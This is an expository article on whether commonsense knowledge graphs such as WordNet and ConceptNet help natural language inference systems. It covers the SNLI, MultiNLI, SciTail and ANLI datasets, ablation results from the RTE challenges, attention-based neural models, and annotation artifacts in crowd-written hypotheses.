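# Commonsense knowledge in natural language inference: why neural models fail without it, and whether knowledge graphs help

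## What natural language inference asks, and what a commonsense knowledge graph contains

In natural language inference, also called recognizing textual entailment, a system reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides what the premise implies about the hypothesis. It answers with one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is very likely true given the premise, contradiction if it is very likely false, and neutral if the premise leaves the question open. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) explain in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that the task became a standard test of language understanding because it demands little beyond working out what the sentences mean, whereas translation and question answering also demand other hard skills.

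Judging whether one sentence follows from another often takes knowledge that neither sentence contains. Neural models have often failed on such pairs, and since the late 2010s researchers have tried to fix this by connecting the models to databases of facts. Whether that works, and whether the facts are the reason when accuracy improves, depends a good deal on how the task, the test data and the databases are designed.

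*Bilinear Fusion of Commonsense Knowledge with Attention-Based NLI Models* (Gajbhiye, Winterbottom and colleagues, 2020) repeats the usual definition of entailment, in which a text T entails a hypothesis H when people who read T would normally conclude that H is "most likely true". This is looser than logical entailment, which requires that H be true in every situation where T is. Under the usual definition, typical readers draw on background knowledge, and H only has to be likely.

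In one of their examples, the premise is a photo caption, "Two young girls hang tinsel on a Christmas tree" (the original also mentions a room with blue curtains), and the hypothesis is "Two girls are decorating their Christmas tree". Most of the hypothesis matches the premise word for word, but "decorating" corresponds only to "hang tinsel". A reader answers entailment because they know that tinsel is a decoration and that hanging a decoration on something is a way of decorating it.

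A knowledge graph, which is a database of concepts joined by labelled relations, can supply part of this. It stores each fact as a triple of head, relation and tail, here (tinsel, IsA, decoration). This triple covers only the first of the reader's two steps, so the model still has to learn from somewhere else how to get from the noun "decoration" to the act of decorating. A smaller gap is that the premise doesn't establish that the tree belongs to the girls, so a logician would object to "their", though a typical reader would not notice. Gajbhiye and colleagues also retrieved the triple (tree, RelatedTo, christmas) for this pair, which seems to add nothing, since both sentences already mention a Christmas tree.

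The useful triple, that tinsel is a decoration, does not determine the label either. It holds whichever hypothesis is used, but the label would be neutral if the hypothesis were "The girls are decorating the tree for a school party" and contradiction if it were "The girls are taking the decorations off the tree".

*Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) separates three kinds of knowledge that a reader may draw on. The survey uses "natural language inference" broadly, for any conclusion that goes beyond the text, so it also covers question answering and pronoun resolution. Linguistic knowledge is knowledge of the language itself, such as grammar and word meaning. It is enough to infer that a very sad little girl is very unhappy, an example from the test set in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz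 and Goldberg, 2018). Common knowledge consists of well-known facts that people state outright, for instance that canine distemper is a disease of domestic animals. Commonsense knowledge is what most people consider too obvious to mention. In an example the survey borrows from Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, a six-foot person is holding a two-foot person, and if you hear that they are father and son, you do not need to ask which is which.

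The three kinds overlap. The fact that tinsel is a decoration could count as a dictionary entry or as everyday experience, and its form is that of a lexical relation (a relation between word meanings), since "decoration" is a hypernym, or more general word, of "tinsel". A model that improves after receiving "commonsense" triples may therefore have gained only vocabulary.

### Four datasets

Most of this research began with the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed crowd workers captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs, without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, "using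 only the caption and what you know about the world". This instruction brought background knowledge into the data. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the example answers were that there are animals outdoors (true), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (possibly true) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (false). About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, split evenly among the three labels.

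To check the labels, four more people judged each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%. People agreed most about contradiction and least about neutral, plausibly because there is no sharp line between "open" and "likely". A single annotator's label matched the majority 89% of the time, so test accuracies in the high eighties are close to that of an individual person. The test set has about 10,000 pairs, which gives an accuracy of 88% a standard error of roughly a third of a percentage point. A gain of half a point from added knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge helps.

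Bowman and colleagues chose captions partly because contradiction is hard to define. In their example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences report the same sinking. If they may report different sinkings, both can be true and the label is neutral. Neither assumption works well for arbitrary sentences. If two sentences may describe different events, hardly anything except sweeping universal statements produces a contradiction. If they must describe the same event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts one about somebody's sandwich. Captions reduce the problem because both sentences describe one photograph. A worker who reads that a dog is lying in the grass can assume that the dog is the most prominent thing in the picture, and that a new caption about a dog refers to the same one.

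This rule changes which facts a model needs. Glockner and colleagues label the pair "The man is holding a saxophone" and "The man is holding an electric guitar" a contradiction, although a man could hold both. The label assumes that the premise mentions whatever is most prominent in the scene, so a man with two instruments would have got a different caption. To predict the label, a model needs to know that saxophones and electric guitars are different instruments (co-hyponyms, or words under the same more general word). It also needs the dataset's convention, which it can learn only from training pairs. Older entailment datasets had no such convention, and Glockner and colleagues note that a president's visit to Alabama and a president's visit to Mississippi would count as neutral there. The same fact can thus support different labels in different datasets, which is one reason to doubt that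 a gain on SNLI will carry over to other datasets.

Captions describe visible scenes in short sentences and rarely mention time, belief or possibility. Williams and colleagues collected MultiNLI, about 433,000 pairs, to widen the range. Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. They average 22 words, compared with 14 in SNLI. Crowd workers again wrote one hypothesis per label. Only five genres appear in the training data, so a matched test covers those five and a mismatched test covers the other five. Some pairs depend heavily on everyday knowledge. For example, one premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian", and its hypothesis is that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. The label is neutral, but one of the four people who checked it chose entailment.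 Seeing why this is a close call requires some knowledge of what lacto-vegetarians eat and why people choose diets.

People wrote the hypotheses in both of these datasets specifically for the task. Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018) built *SCITAIL* from text that was not written to test inference. They turned school science questions and their correct answers into statements, which became the hypotheses, and retrieved up to 40 web sentences per question as candidate premises. One hypothesis is that stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes. A sentence on how water travels through "thin, hollow tubes in the xylem" entails it. An instruction to cut plant stems and insert them into tubing in a pan of water shares many words with the hypothesis but is neutral.

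Five workers judged each sentence, and Khot and colleagues kept only the clear cases, discarding sentences that gave partial support, which left 27,026 pairs. They also dropped the contradiction label because contradictions were rare in a pilot. SciTail therefore has two labels, entailment and neutral, and no separate label for a model to predict when it knows that two words are opposites. Always answering neutral is right about 60% of the time on its test set, whereas always giving the same answer on SNLI is right about a third of the time.

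For the fourth dataset, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers tried to write hypotheses that a model would label incorrectly. Each worker received a passage of several sentences and a target label. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When an attempt succeeded, at least two other people checked that the worker's label was right. One passage reports that the Mexican journalist Roberto Javier Mora García was assassinated. A worker wrote that another individual "laid waste to" him, and the model missed the entailment.

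Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. After each of the first two, they trained a stronger model with the new examples added, and in the third they went beyond Wikipedia to news, fiction, courtroom speech and how-to articles. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has 162,865 training pairs. Its development and test sets contain only examples that fooled their round's model. The target model from round one therefore gets 0% on the round-one test by construction, a score that reflects how the test was built as much as how well the model performs.

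| Dataset | Training / development / test pairs | Premises | Hypotheses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,152 / 10,000 / 10,000 | Photo captions | Crowd workers | Three |
| MultiNLI | 392,702 / 20,000 / 20,000 | Ten genres of speech and writing | Crowd workers | Three |
| SciTail | 23,596 / 1,304 / 2,126 | Web sentences | Science questions with their answers | Entailment, neutral |
| ANLI | 162,865 / 3,200 / 3,200 | Wikipedia, later also news, fiction and others | Crowd workers trying to fool a model | Three |

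SciTail's test set is small enough that its standard error is close to a full percentage point, about three times that of SNLI.

### Three sources of facts

WordNet is an English dictionary in the form of a graph, which lexicographers at Princeton University built by hand. It connects word senses by lexical relations: synonym, antonym, hypernym, and part-whole. Glockner and colleagues use these relations to predict the label when two sentences differ by a single word. They predict entailment if the two words are synonyms or if the premise's word is more specific. They predict neutral if the premise's word is more general, since a couple drinking wine may or may not be drinking champagne. They predict contradiction if the words are antonyms, or if they share a more general word no more than two steps up, as two musical instruments would.

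The last prediction is the least reliable. It depends on SNLI's convention about single scenes, and even under that convention, two words can share a general term without excluding each other. For example, "student" and "athlete" both fall under "person", and many people are both.

ConceptNet is broader and much messier. According to ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, it goes back to Open Mind Common Sense, a project that began in 1999 at the MIT Media Lab and collected everyday facts from volunteers through a website. Its lead developer, Speer (2020), recalls in *ConceptNet in Context* that the motivating example was a web search for "my cat is sick" by somebody who wants a vet nearby. Later versions of ConceptNet added other material, including WordNet, part of DBpedia (facts extracted from Wikipedia's infoboxes), and online word-association games.

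*ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a graph of more than 21 million edges, or triples, between more than 8 million nodes, of which about 1.5 million are English. The edges are sorted under 36 core relations. Relations such as UsedFor, CapableOf, PartOf, Causes and HasPrerequisite are what people usually mean by commonsense knowledge, but they make up a modest part of the graph. Most of it is multilingual dictionary data, with 18.1 million edges coming from the online dictionary Wiktionary alone.

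ConceptNet's most common relation, RelatedTo, is also its least informative. The project's documentation, *Relations* (2019), describes it as "the most general relation", used when the data show some positive connection between two terms but not which one. In *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, Shen and Kejriwal (2020) randomly sampled 4 million triples from version 5.7, across all its languages. The sample contained more than a million RelatedTo triples, compared with 2,601 Antonym, 2,146 CapableOf and 73 Entails triples.

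This is awkward for inference because the link between "tree" and "christmas" is compatible with any of the three labels. Speer and colleagues add that the specific relations mostly connect common words, while rarer words usually have only Synonym and RelatedTo, so the graph tends to be vaguest where a model trained on ordinary text has seen the fewest examples.

Ambiguity is another difficulty. A ConceptNet node is usually a word or phrase as it appears in text, with its senses lumped together, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share a node. This makes it easy to look up facts for a sentence, but also easy to retrieve facts about the wrong sense. Edges also come without context. For example, ConceptNet's notes on version 5.8 explain that Wiktionary definitions of slurs had become plain links between ordinary words and hateful synonyms. The developers began filtering out such entries,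 along with archaic meanings.

As of December 2026, ConceptNet seems to be available but no longer under development. The newest entry in the blog index *Posts about ConceptNet* (Speer, 2021) is from April 2021, and the last release among the posts is version 5.8, from May 2020. The code repository was last changed in January 2023, according to a catalogue record refreshed in September 2024 (ecosyste.ms, *ConceptNet*). Version 5.8 updated the French and German Wiktionary data but not the English, because the developers' parser could not yet read Wiktionary's new formatting. The age of the data hardly matters for most of the facts at issue here, such as that tinsel is a decoration, but it matters more for new words and objects. Any errors in the English data will probably remain unless users fix them.

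The third graph, Aristo Tuple, holds science facts in the same head, relation, tail form. It is narrower than ConceptNet and suits SciTail, whose hypotheses come from science exams. Gajbhiye and colleagues use both graphs on SciTail, which allows a comparison between general and specialised knowledge.

### How neural models represent words, pairs and facts

A neural model first converts each word into a word vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Programs learn these vectors from raw text, for example by predicting a word from its neighbours, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Speer and colleagues report that two widely used sets are word2vec, trained on 100 billion words of news, and GloVe, trained on 840 billion words from the web. Word vectors capture whether two words are related much better than how they are related. "Happy" and "joyful"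 have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences, and so do "saxophone" and "guitar", but on SNLI the first pair suggests entailment and the second suggests contradiction.

To compare two sentences, many models use attention, which works as a soft alignment of words. For each hypothesis word $i$ the model computes a score $e_{ij}$ against every premise word $j$, and then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

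$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_{ik})}$$

It then averages the premise's word vectors using these weights and compares the result with the hypothesis word. For "decorating", a good alignment would put most of the weight on "hang" and "tinsel". The alignment is soft because the weight can spread over several words. Two models that Glockner and colleagues tested work roughly this way. Decomposable Attention compares the aligned words and combines the comparisons into one prediction. ESIM, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model, first runs each sentence through a recurrent network, so that a word's vector also reflects the words around it. Attention determines which words to compare, but to judge whether those words agree or conflict, the model has to rely on its vectors, its training pairs or some outside source.

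Fine-tuning means taking numbers learned in earlier training and training them further on the task at hand. It can apply to word vectors alone. ESIM adjusts its GloVe vectors while it learns from SNLI, so it can move "saxophone" and "guitar" apart if that helps it fit the training pairs, whereas Decomposable Attention leaves its GloVe vectors fixed. Fine-tuning can also apply to a whole network. Researchers take BERT and RoBERTa, the language models that the ANLI writers tried to fool, after pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled text and fine-tune them on labelled pairs.

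Knowledge graph embeddings extend the idea of word vectors to triples. The program learns a vector for every concept and every relation so that true triples score higher than false ones. Gajbhiye and colleagues use holographic embeddings, which score a triple with head $h$, relation $r$ and tail $t$ as

$$f_r(h,t) = \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} r_i \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} h_k \, t_{(k+i) \bmod d}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The inner sum multiplies the head's numbers by the tail's after shifting the tail along by $i$ places, and the relation's vector decides how much each shift counts. Because only the tail shifts, swapping head and tail generally changes the score, as it should: tinsel is a decoration, but a decoration need not be tinsel. For training, the program takes a triple from the graph, replaces its tail with random concepts to make false triples, and adjusts the vectors until the true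 one outscores the false ones by a set margin.

The resulting vectors represent the graph's facts only roughly. Gajbhiye and colleagues tested how well theirs could tell true triples from false ones, where guessing would normally get about half right. They reached 64.0% for ConceptNet facts chosen to match SNLI's vocabulary, and for SciTail's vocabulary they reached 62.8% with ConceptNet and 69.4% with Aristo Tuple. Shen and Kejriwal, who used a different embedding method, found that triples with the relation Desires and triples with its negation, NotDesires, were almost indistinguishable by position in the vector space, although a classifier trained for the purpose could still separate them. In an inference task, whether someone wants something often determines whether the answer is entailment or contradiction.

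## 2005–2014: knowledge resources in the first entailment systems

Researchers were giving entailment systems outside facts, and trying to measure what those facts contributed, a decade before SNLI appeared. Most of this work took place in the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, contests in which every team's system labelled the same pairs of texts. PASCAL, a European research network, started the series, and the first workshop took place in Southampton in April 2005 (*Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop*). In 2008 the contests moved to the Text Analysis Conference, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

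In the first three rounds, systems only had to decide whether the premise entailed the hypothesis. Later rounds also offered a three-way version with contradiction and "unknown", which corresponds to neutral. *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, describes the 2009 round, RTE-5. Its 600 test pairs were 50% entailment, 35% unknown and 15% contradiction. Annotators wrote the pairs by hand, starting from material for web search, question answering and information extraction. The organizers kept a pair only if three annotators agreed on its label, and they discarded about a quarter of the pairs. As a result, RTE-5 had cleaner labels than SNLI but far fewer pairs.

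### How much world knowledge belongs in the task

The RTE challenges used the usual definition of entailment, which allows an inference to rely on anything a typical reader knows. Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to this in 2005, arguing that the first challenge mixed conclusions that follow from the meaning of the words with conclusions that follow only from facts about the world. They wanted test builders to mark the difference and limit the outside knowledge a pair may require. Without such limits, researchers can't tell from a wrong answer whether the system misread a sentence or lacked a fact.

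Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that ordinary people can judge what follows from a text without drawing these lines, and that applications need this judgment. For instance, someone searching for evidence that cell phones affect male fertility wants to find an article on mobile phones and sperm counts, even though the article and the search may share only the word "phones". A 2006 talk announcement in Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* likewise describes systems using "any necessary common sense knowledge". According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), both sides did agree that the task was poorly named, because linguists use "entailment" for something stricter.

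The organizers kept the inclusive definition but added a limit. *The Sixth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues) states that entailment can rest on the text and background knowledge together, but not on knowledge alone. In one RTE-5 pair, the premise gives the number of children who had died of a viral disease in the Chinese provinces of Henan and Shandong, and the hypothesis is that Shandong is not far from Henan. The hypothesis is true, since the provinces share a border, but the label is "unknown" because nothing in the premise bears on whether it is true. A system that predicted entailment because a database confirmed the hypothesis would get this pair wrong.

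### Two attempts to count the missing knowledge

Clark, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *On the Role of Lexical and World Knowledge in RTE3*, examined 100 entailment pairs, a quarter of those in the RTE-3 test set, and sorted the knowledge a reader needs into 13 categories. Very few pairs needed only grammar and simple lexical relations such as synonyms and hypernyms. The largest category was general world knowledge, meaning small facts about how things usually go that are not part of any word's definition. For example, "bears kill people" entails "bears attack people" because a bear that kills somebody normally attacks them first.

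Other pairs depended on knowing a typical sequence of events. In one, the premise is that a person was the target of a letter bomb, and the hypothesis is that somebody sent that person one. Clark and colleagues point out that the hypothesis would also follow with "mailed" or "delivered" but not with "thrown at", although all of these verbs go naturally with bombs or letters.

Their categories overlap, and they concede that the boundaries are somewhat subjective. They also studied only entailments, so their results don't show what a system needs in order to recognize a contradiction or a hypothesis that the text neither entails nor contradicts.

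LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, started with the 600 test pairs of RTE-5. They dropped the unknown pairs and those that a system could settle mostly with linguistic knowledge, synonyms, hypernyms and pronoun resolution. This left 108 pairs, 18% of the test set and somewhat more than a quarter of the pairs labelled entailment or contradiction. One author then spent more than three months writing a step-by-step argument for each pair. For a premise about a mother with four of her octuplets at home and six other children, the steps are that octuplets are eight children and that eight plus six is fourteen.

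These arguments contained 221 statements of background knowledge, about two per pair. Five undergraduates sorted the statements into 20 categories. Their overall agreement was fairly good (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.678, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

| Type of knowledge | Share of the 221 statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 16.5% | Sydney is in Australia |
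| Functionality | 8.7% | A person has only one father |
| Definitions | 7.8% | A seat is an object that holds one person |
| Preconditions | 7.1% | A naturalized citizen was not born in the country |
| Support or opposition | 6.6% | Someone who founds a thing supports it |
| Arithmetic | 6.1% | 115 passengers and 6 crew are 121 people |
| Membership | 5.2% | A minister is part of the government |
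| Cause and effect | 4.9% | Someone welcomed into an organization belongs to it |

The largest category, geography, is common knowledge in Storks and colleagues' sense rather than commonsense knowledge. Much of the rest would be hard to put into a knowledge graph. For example, "a person has only one father" is a rule about a relation (functionality), which no single triple expresses, and nobody would store sums one by one. Functionality, arithmetic, transitivity, combining weak evidence, and assuming that the text mentions everything relevant make up about a fifth of the statements.

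That last assumption resembles SNLI's convention about photographs. In one pair, a man pleads guilty to fraud and making a false report, and the hypothesis that he is accused of robbery contradicts the text only if he faced no other charges.

The two studies give quite different impressions of how often outside knowledge matters, partly because Clark and colleagues counted every kind of knowledge that a pair drew on, whereas LoBue and Yates set aside the pairs that linguistic knowledge mostly settles. They also used different datasets, and LoBue and Yates warn that another person might have reached the same label by a different argument. Neither figure can safely be taken as the true share of pairs that need commonsense knowledge.

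### How systems used the resources

Many systems of the time worked by matching words in the hypothesis to words in the premise. This was a reasonable start, because in the RTE-3 data the premise contained on average 71% of the hypothesis's words when it entailed the hypothesis and 54% when it did not. Systems used outside resources mostly to match more words.

WordNet was the most popular knowledge resource in the first entailment systems. A system might count a hypothesis word as matched if the premise contained a synonym, or a more specific word up to two levels below it in WordNet's hierarchy. Some systems matched words much more loosely. The entry listed as Rhodes1 matched any two words at most two links apart in WordNet, whatever the type of link. By this rule "wheat" matches "corn", since both are one link from "cereal", so a sentence about a wheat harvest would support a hypothesis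 about a corn harvest.

Paraphrase rules covered longer expressions. DIRT, a collection of about 12 million such rules learned automatically from text, contains entries such as "if X kills Y, then X attacks Y". Clark and colleagues gave nine examples of general world knowledge and found that DIRT supported three of them, but one of the three rules, "if X shoots Y, then X murders Y", is often false. VerbOcean, a smaller collection, records relations between verbs, for instance that "kill" is stronger than "injure". One team turned this "stronger than" relation into 18,232 entailment rules.

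Teams extracted rules for single words from Wikipedia, using its definition sentences, links, and the redirects that send readers from one title to another. They also used it to connect names, such as those of people and places.

A few systems tried to reason more explicitly. Clark and colleagues translated both sentences into logical clauses and looked for WordNet relations and DIRT rules that would turn one into the other. When the system found a match, it could print its reasons. In one example, it concluded that the Salvation Army collaborates with a county because the charity operates a shelter under a contract with the county. It reasoned that "operate" means roughly the same as "work", and that those who work with somebody collaborate with them. The conclusion is right, but the middle step is doubtful, because operating a shelter is not the same as working with a county.

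This system scored 50.9% at RTE-3 in 2007 and 52.6% after further work, while guessing would score about 50%. In *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, a note written in 2010, Clark (2018) acknowledged that knowledge-intensive methods had not had much success in the RTE evaluations, though he still thought an intelligent system should have such knowledge.

### Taking one resource away at a time

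The RTE-5 organizers required ablation tests, in which each team removed one component from its system, reran the system on the test set and reported the change in accuracy. Teams submitted 82 tests, but 28 removed something other than a knowledge resource and 16 removed several things together. Bentivogli and colleagues kept the other 38, though their breakdown covers 37.

| Resource removed | Tests | Accuracy fell (the resource had helped) | No change | Accuracy rose (the resource had hurt) |
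|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 19 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| VerbOcean | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| FrameNet (typical situations and their participants) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DIRT | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Earlier RTE data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PropBank (verbs and their arguments) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The resource helped in 19 tests, hurt in 11 and made no difference in 7. Most of the effects were small. *RTE5*, a fuller list hosted by the Association for Computational Linguistics, gives the exact change for each of 20 WordNet removals. On the two-way task, WordNet's effect ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 2, with a median gain of about 0.17 points, or one pair out of 600.

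If removing WordNet changes a system's answer on 60 of the 600 pairs, and each change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse, the standard error of the net effect is about 1.3 points. Fourteen of the 20 effects are no larger than one point, so they are compatible with WordNet making no difference. The two gains of 4 points, in systems from Boeing and the University of Illinois, are harder to explain by chance.

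In the same list, some resources helped one version of a system and hurt another. When the University of Alicante removed its WordNet similarity measure from two versions of its system, the score on the two-way task fell by 0.83 points in one and rose by 0.5 in the other. The PeMoZa team found that WordNet's links between related word forms lowered one run's score by 0.5 points and raised another's by 1 point, while WordNet's verb entailments helped the first run and hurt the second.

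More careful use of WordNet did not bring larger gains. The crude two-link rule in Rhodes1 added 3.17 points, while the one system that lost 2 points used WordNet only for synonyms. The strongest system in the contest, from the Alexandru Ioan Cuza University in Romania, reached 73.5%. It gained 1 point from WordNet and an extended version of WordNet, and 6.17 points from a module that recognized and compared names, numbers and dates, partly using Wikipedia.

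RTE-6 extended the tests to tools such as parsers and replaced isolated pairs with a search task. For each hypothesis, systems had to pick out the entailing sentences from up to 100 candidates taken from news articles. They were now scored by F-measure, which combines precision (the share of chosen sentences that are correct) with recall (the share of correct sentences that were chosen). RTE-7 kept this format. Its results in ACL's *RTE7* include 17 tests that removed a knowledge resource, not counting components for recognizing names and linking pronouns. The resource had helped in ten cases, hurt in six and made no difference in one.

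The systems that gained the most from knowledge resources were weak. Jadavpur University's system lost 9.81 points without WordNet, and one from Shanghai Jiao Tong University lost 8.89 without Wikipedia and 5.93 without VerbOcean. Even with these resources, they scored 29.81 and 22.17, below the 37.41 achieved by choosing the search engine's top five sentences, according to Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*. Removing WordNet from the other seven systems tested this way changed their scores by less than a point. One of those seven was weaker still, so a low starting score did not guarantee a large gain.

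An ablation test shows what a component adds to one system, given everything else in it. If WordNet and VerbOcean supply the same match, removing either one changes nothing, and both seem useless. A system may also have a threshold, such as answering entailment when 60% of the words match. Removing WordNet then lowers match scores, and accuracy can fall because the threshold is now too high. The result also depends on how the system uses the component. In NIST's *RTE Track Ablation Tests (Main Task)*, removing name recognition from the Romanian team's RTE-7 system raised recall from 25.84 to 49.08 and the F-measure from 27.85 to 36.14. The system was plausibly rejecting correct sentences whenever the names did not match, since knowing which words are names is unlikely to be harmful in itself.

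None of the listed tests replaced a resource with a scrambled version, such as WordNet with its relations shuffled. Such a test would have helped to show how much of a resource's benefit came from correct facts and how much from letting more words match. Letting more words match is presumably part of why the two-link rule helped Rhodes1.

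## 2015–2018: neural models trained on large datasets, and the word knowledge they missed

SNLI had enough labelled pairs to train neural networks for entailment, and by 2016 the leading systems on it no longer used WordNet or any similar resource.

Bowman and colleagues ran a system from the RTE period on a two-way version of their SNLI dataset (entailment or not). Adding WordNet, VerbOcean and some features for sentence structure to the bare system raised accuracy from 72.2% to 75.0% on this data, and from 61.5% to 63.6% on RTE-3. Since the resources and the structural features were added together, these figures don't show how much the resources contributed.

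On the ordinary three-way task, their best neural network scored 77.6%, while a simple classifier that learned which words and word pairs go with each label scored 78.2%. All of their models had trouble with word relations. They answered neutral for pairs that depended on the relation between "beach" and "surf" or between "sprinter" and "runner", although both combinations are common in the training data. Avoiding other errors required more than vocabulary. In one premise, a race car driver leaps from a burning car, and the hypothesis is that the driver is escaping danger. Both the classifier and the network answered neutral.

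### From word vectors to a label

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, argued that a model often doesn't need to work out the meaning of a whole sentence, because matching small pieces is enough. In their example, Bob is in his room and cannot sleep because of the thunder and lightning outside. A model can conclude that Bob is awake just by matching "cannot sleep" with "awake", and can reject "It is sunny outside" by matching "thunder and lightning" with "sunny".

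Their model first looks up a GloVe vector for every word. Let $a_j$ be the vector of the premise's $j$-th word and $b_i$ that of the hypothesis's $i$-th word. A small network $F$ transforms each vector, and the alignment score of two words is

$$e_{ij} = F(b_i)^{T} F(a_j)$$

The model turns these scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ in the usual way and averages the premise's words with them:

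$$\tilde{a}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, a_j$$

The vector $\tilde{a}_i$ stands for the part of the premise that corresponds to the $i$-th word of the hypothesis. A second network, $G$, compares the two:

$$v_i = G([b_i ; \tilde{a}_i])$$

The model also compares each premise word with its counterpart in the hypothesis. It then adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence, and a third network turns the two sums into a score for each label. Training adjusts all three networks together, using only the label of the whole pair as feedback.

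This model has about 382,000 parameters, not counting the word vectors, and it reached 86.3% on SNLI. It adds up the comparisons, so word order does not affect its answer. It predicted entailment for a premise in which horses pull a carriage with a dog in it and a hypothesis in which horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog. Two earlier models that use word order got this pair right.

Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, kept the general plan but made each step sensitive to context. The first recurrent network in their model, ESIM, is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sentence in both directions and produces the vectors $\bar{a}_j$ and $\bar{b}_i$. ESIM scores an alignment by multiplying these vectors directly, and averages as before to get $\tilde{a}_i$. For the comparison it puts four vectors side by side:

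$$m_i = [\bar{b}_i ;\ \tilde{a}_i ;\ \bar{b}_i - \tilde{a}_i ;\ \bar{b}_i \odot \tilde{a}_i]$$

The third is the difference between the word's vector and its counterpart's, and the fourth is their element-by-element product. Chen and colleagues expected these two to help with relations such as contradiction. A second bidirectional LSTM reads the comparisons in order. ESIM then takes the average and maximum of the LSTM's outputs, and a final network chooses the label.

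ESIM scored 88.0%. When Chen and colleagues removed the difference and the product, accuracy fell to 87.0%. When they replaced the first LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, it fell to 86.3%, the same score as decomposable attention.

Neither model contains any facts about words, so whatever it has learned about them must be in the vectors or the networks' weights. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, point out that such models rely on the assumption that all the knowledge needed for inference can be learned from the training pairs. In their example, the premise is "A lady standing in a wheat field" and the hypothesis is "A person standing in a corn field". Alignment is probably the easy part, since "wheat" and "corn" have similar vectors. The comparison step has to produce evidence of contradiction,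 but the difference $\bar{b}_i - \tilde{a}_i$ between two similar vectors is small, much as it would be for synonyms. Unless the model has learned from the training pairs to treat wheat and corn as alternatives, the two words look like a near match.

Outside facts could raise the alignment score of related words, supply the comparison step with the relation between two aligned words, or give related words more weight in pooling. Chen and colleagues proposed WordNet as a subject for future work on ESIM, but their first version had no such input.

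Decomposable attention is also limited because its GloVe vectors stay fixed. It learns only a projection that maps each one from 300 numbers to 200. Since the same projection applies to every word, the model can't move "wheat" away from "corn" without affecting the rest of the vocabulary.

Parikh and colleagues saw the consequences in their error analysis. In one pair, a woman closes her eyes as she plays the cello in the premise, and her eyes are open in the hypothesis. All the models they compared answered entailment, and in many of the errors the models shared, they missed one critical word in this way. In another pair, dogs play with a tennis ball in the premise and watch a tennis match in the hypothesis. Parikh and colleagues suspected that the word vectors were too coarse to separate "play" from "watch".

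### Labels that need no premise

These models reached accuracies in the high eighties on SNLI, but in 2018 several groups found that part of that accuracy had a simpler source than the knowledge SNLI requires. High accuracy therefore did not show that the models had learned most of that knowledge.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a basic text classifier on single words and two-word sequences from the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the test pairs in SNLI, 53.9% in MultiNLI's matched test set and 52.3% in its mismatched test set. Always choosing the most frequent label gets about 35% on each.

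They traced this to annotation artifacts, patterns that the crowd workers' habits left in the hypotheses. To write an entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" point to entailment. To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a detail or a purpose. For example, the neutral hypothesis for a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock adds that she does it to help provide for her family. For contradictions, they used negations such as "nobody" and "no", or said that somebody was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photograph. The word "cat" also points to contradiction, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

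Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose example answers also used a general word ("animals") and a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. Neutral hypotheses have a median of nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

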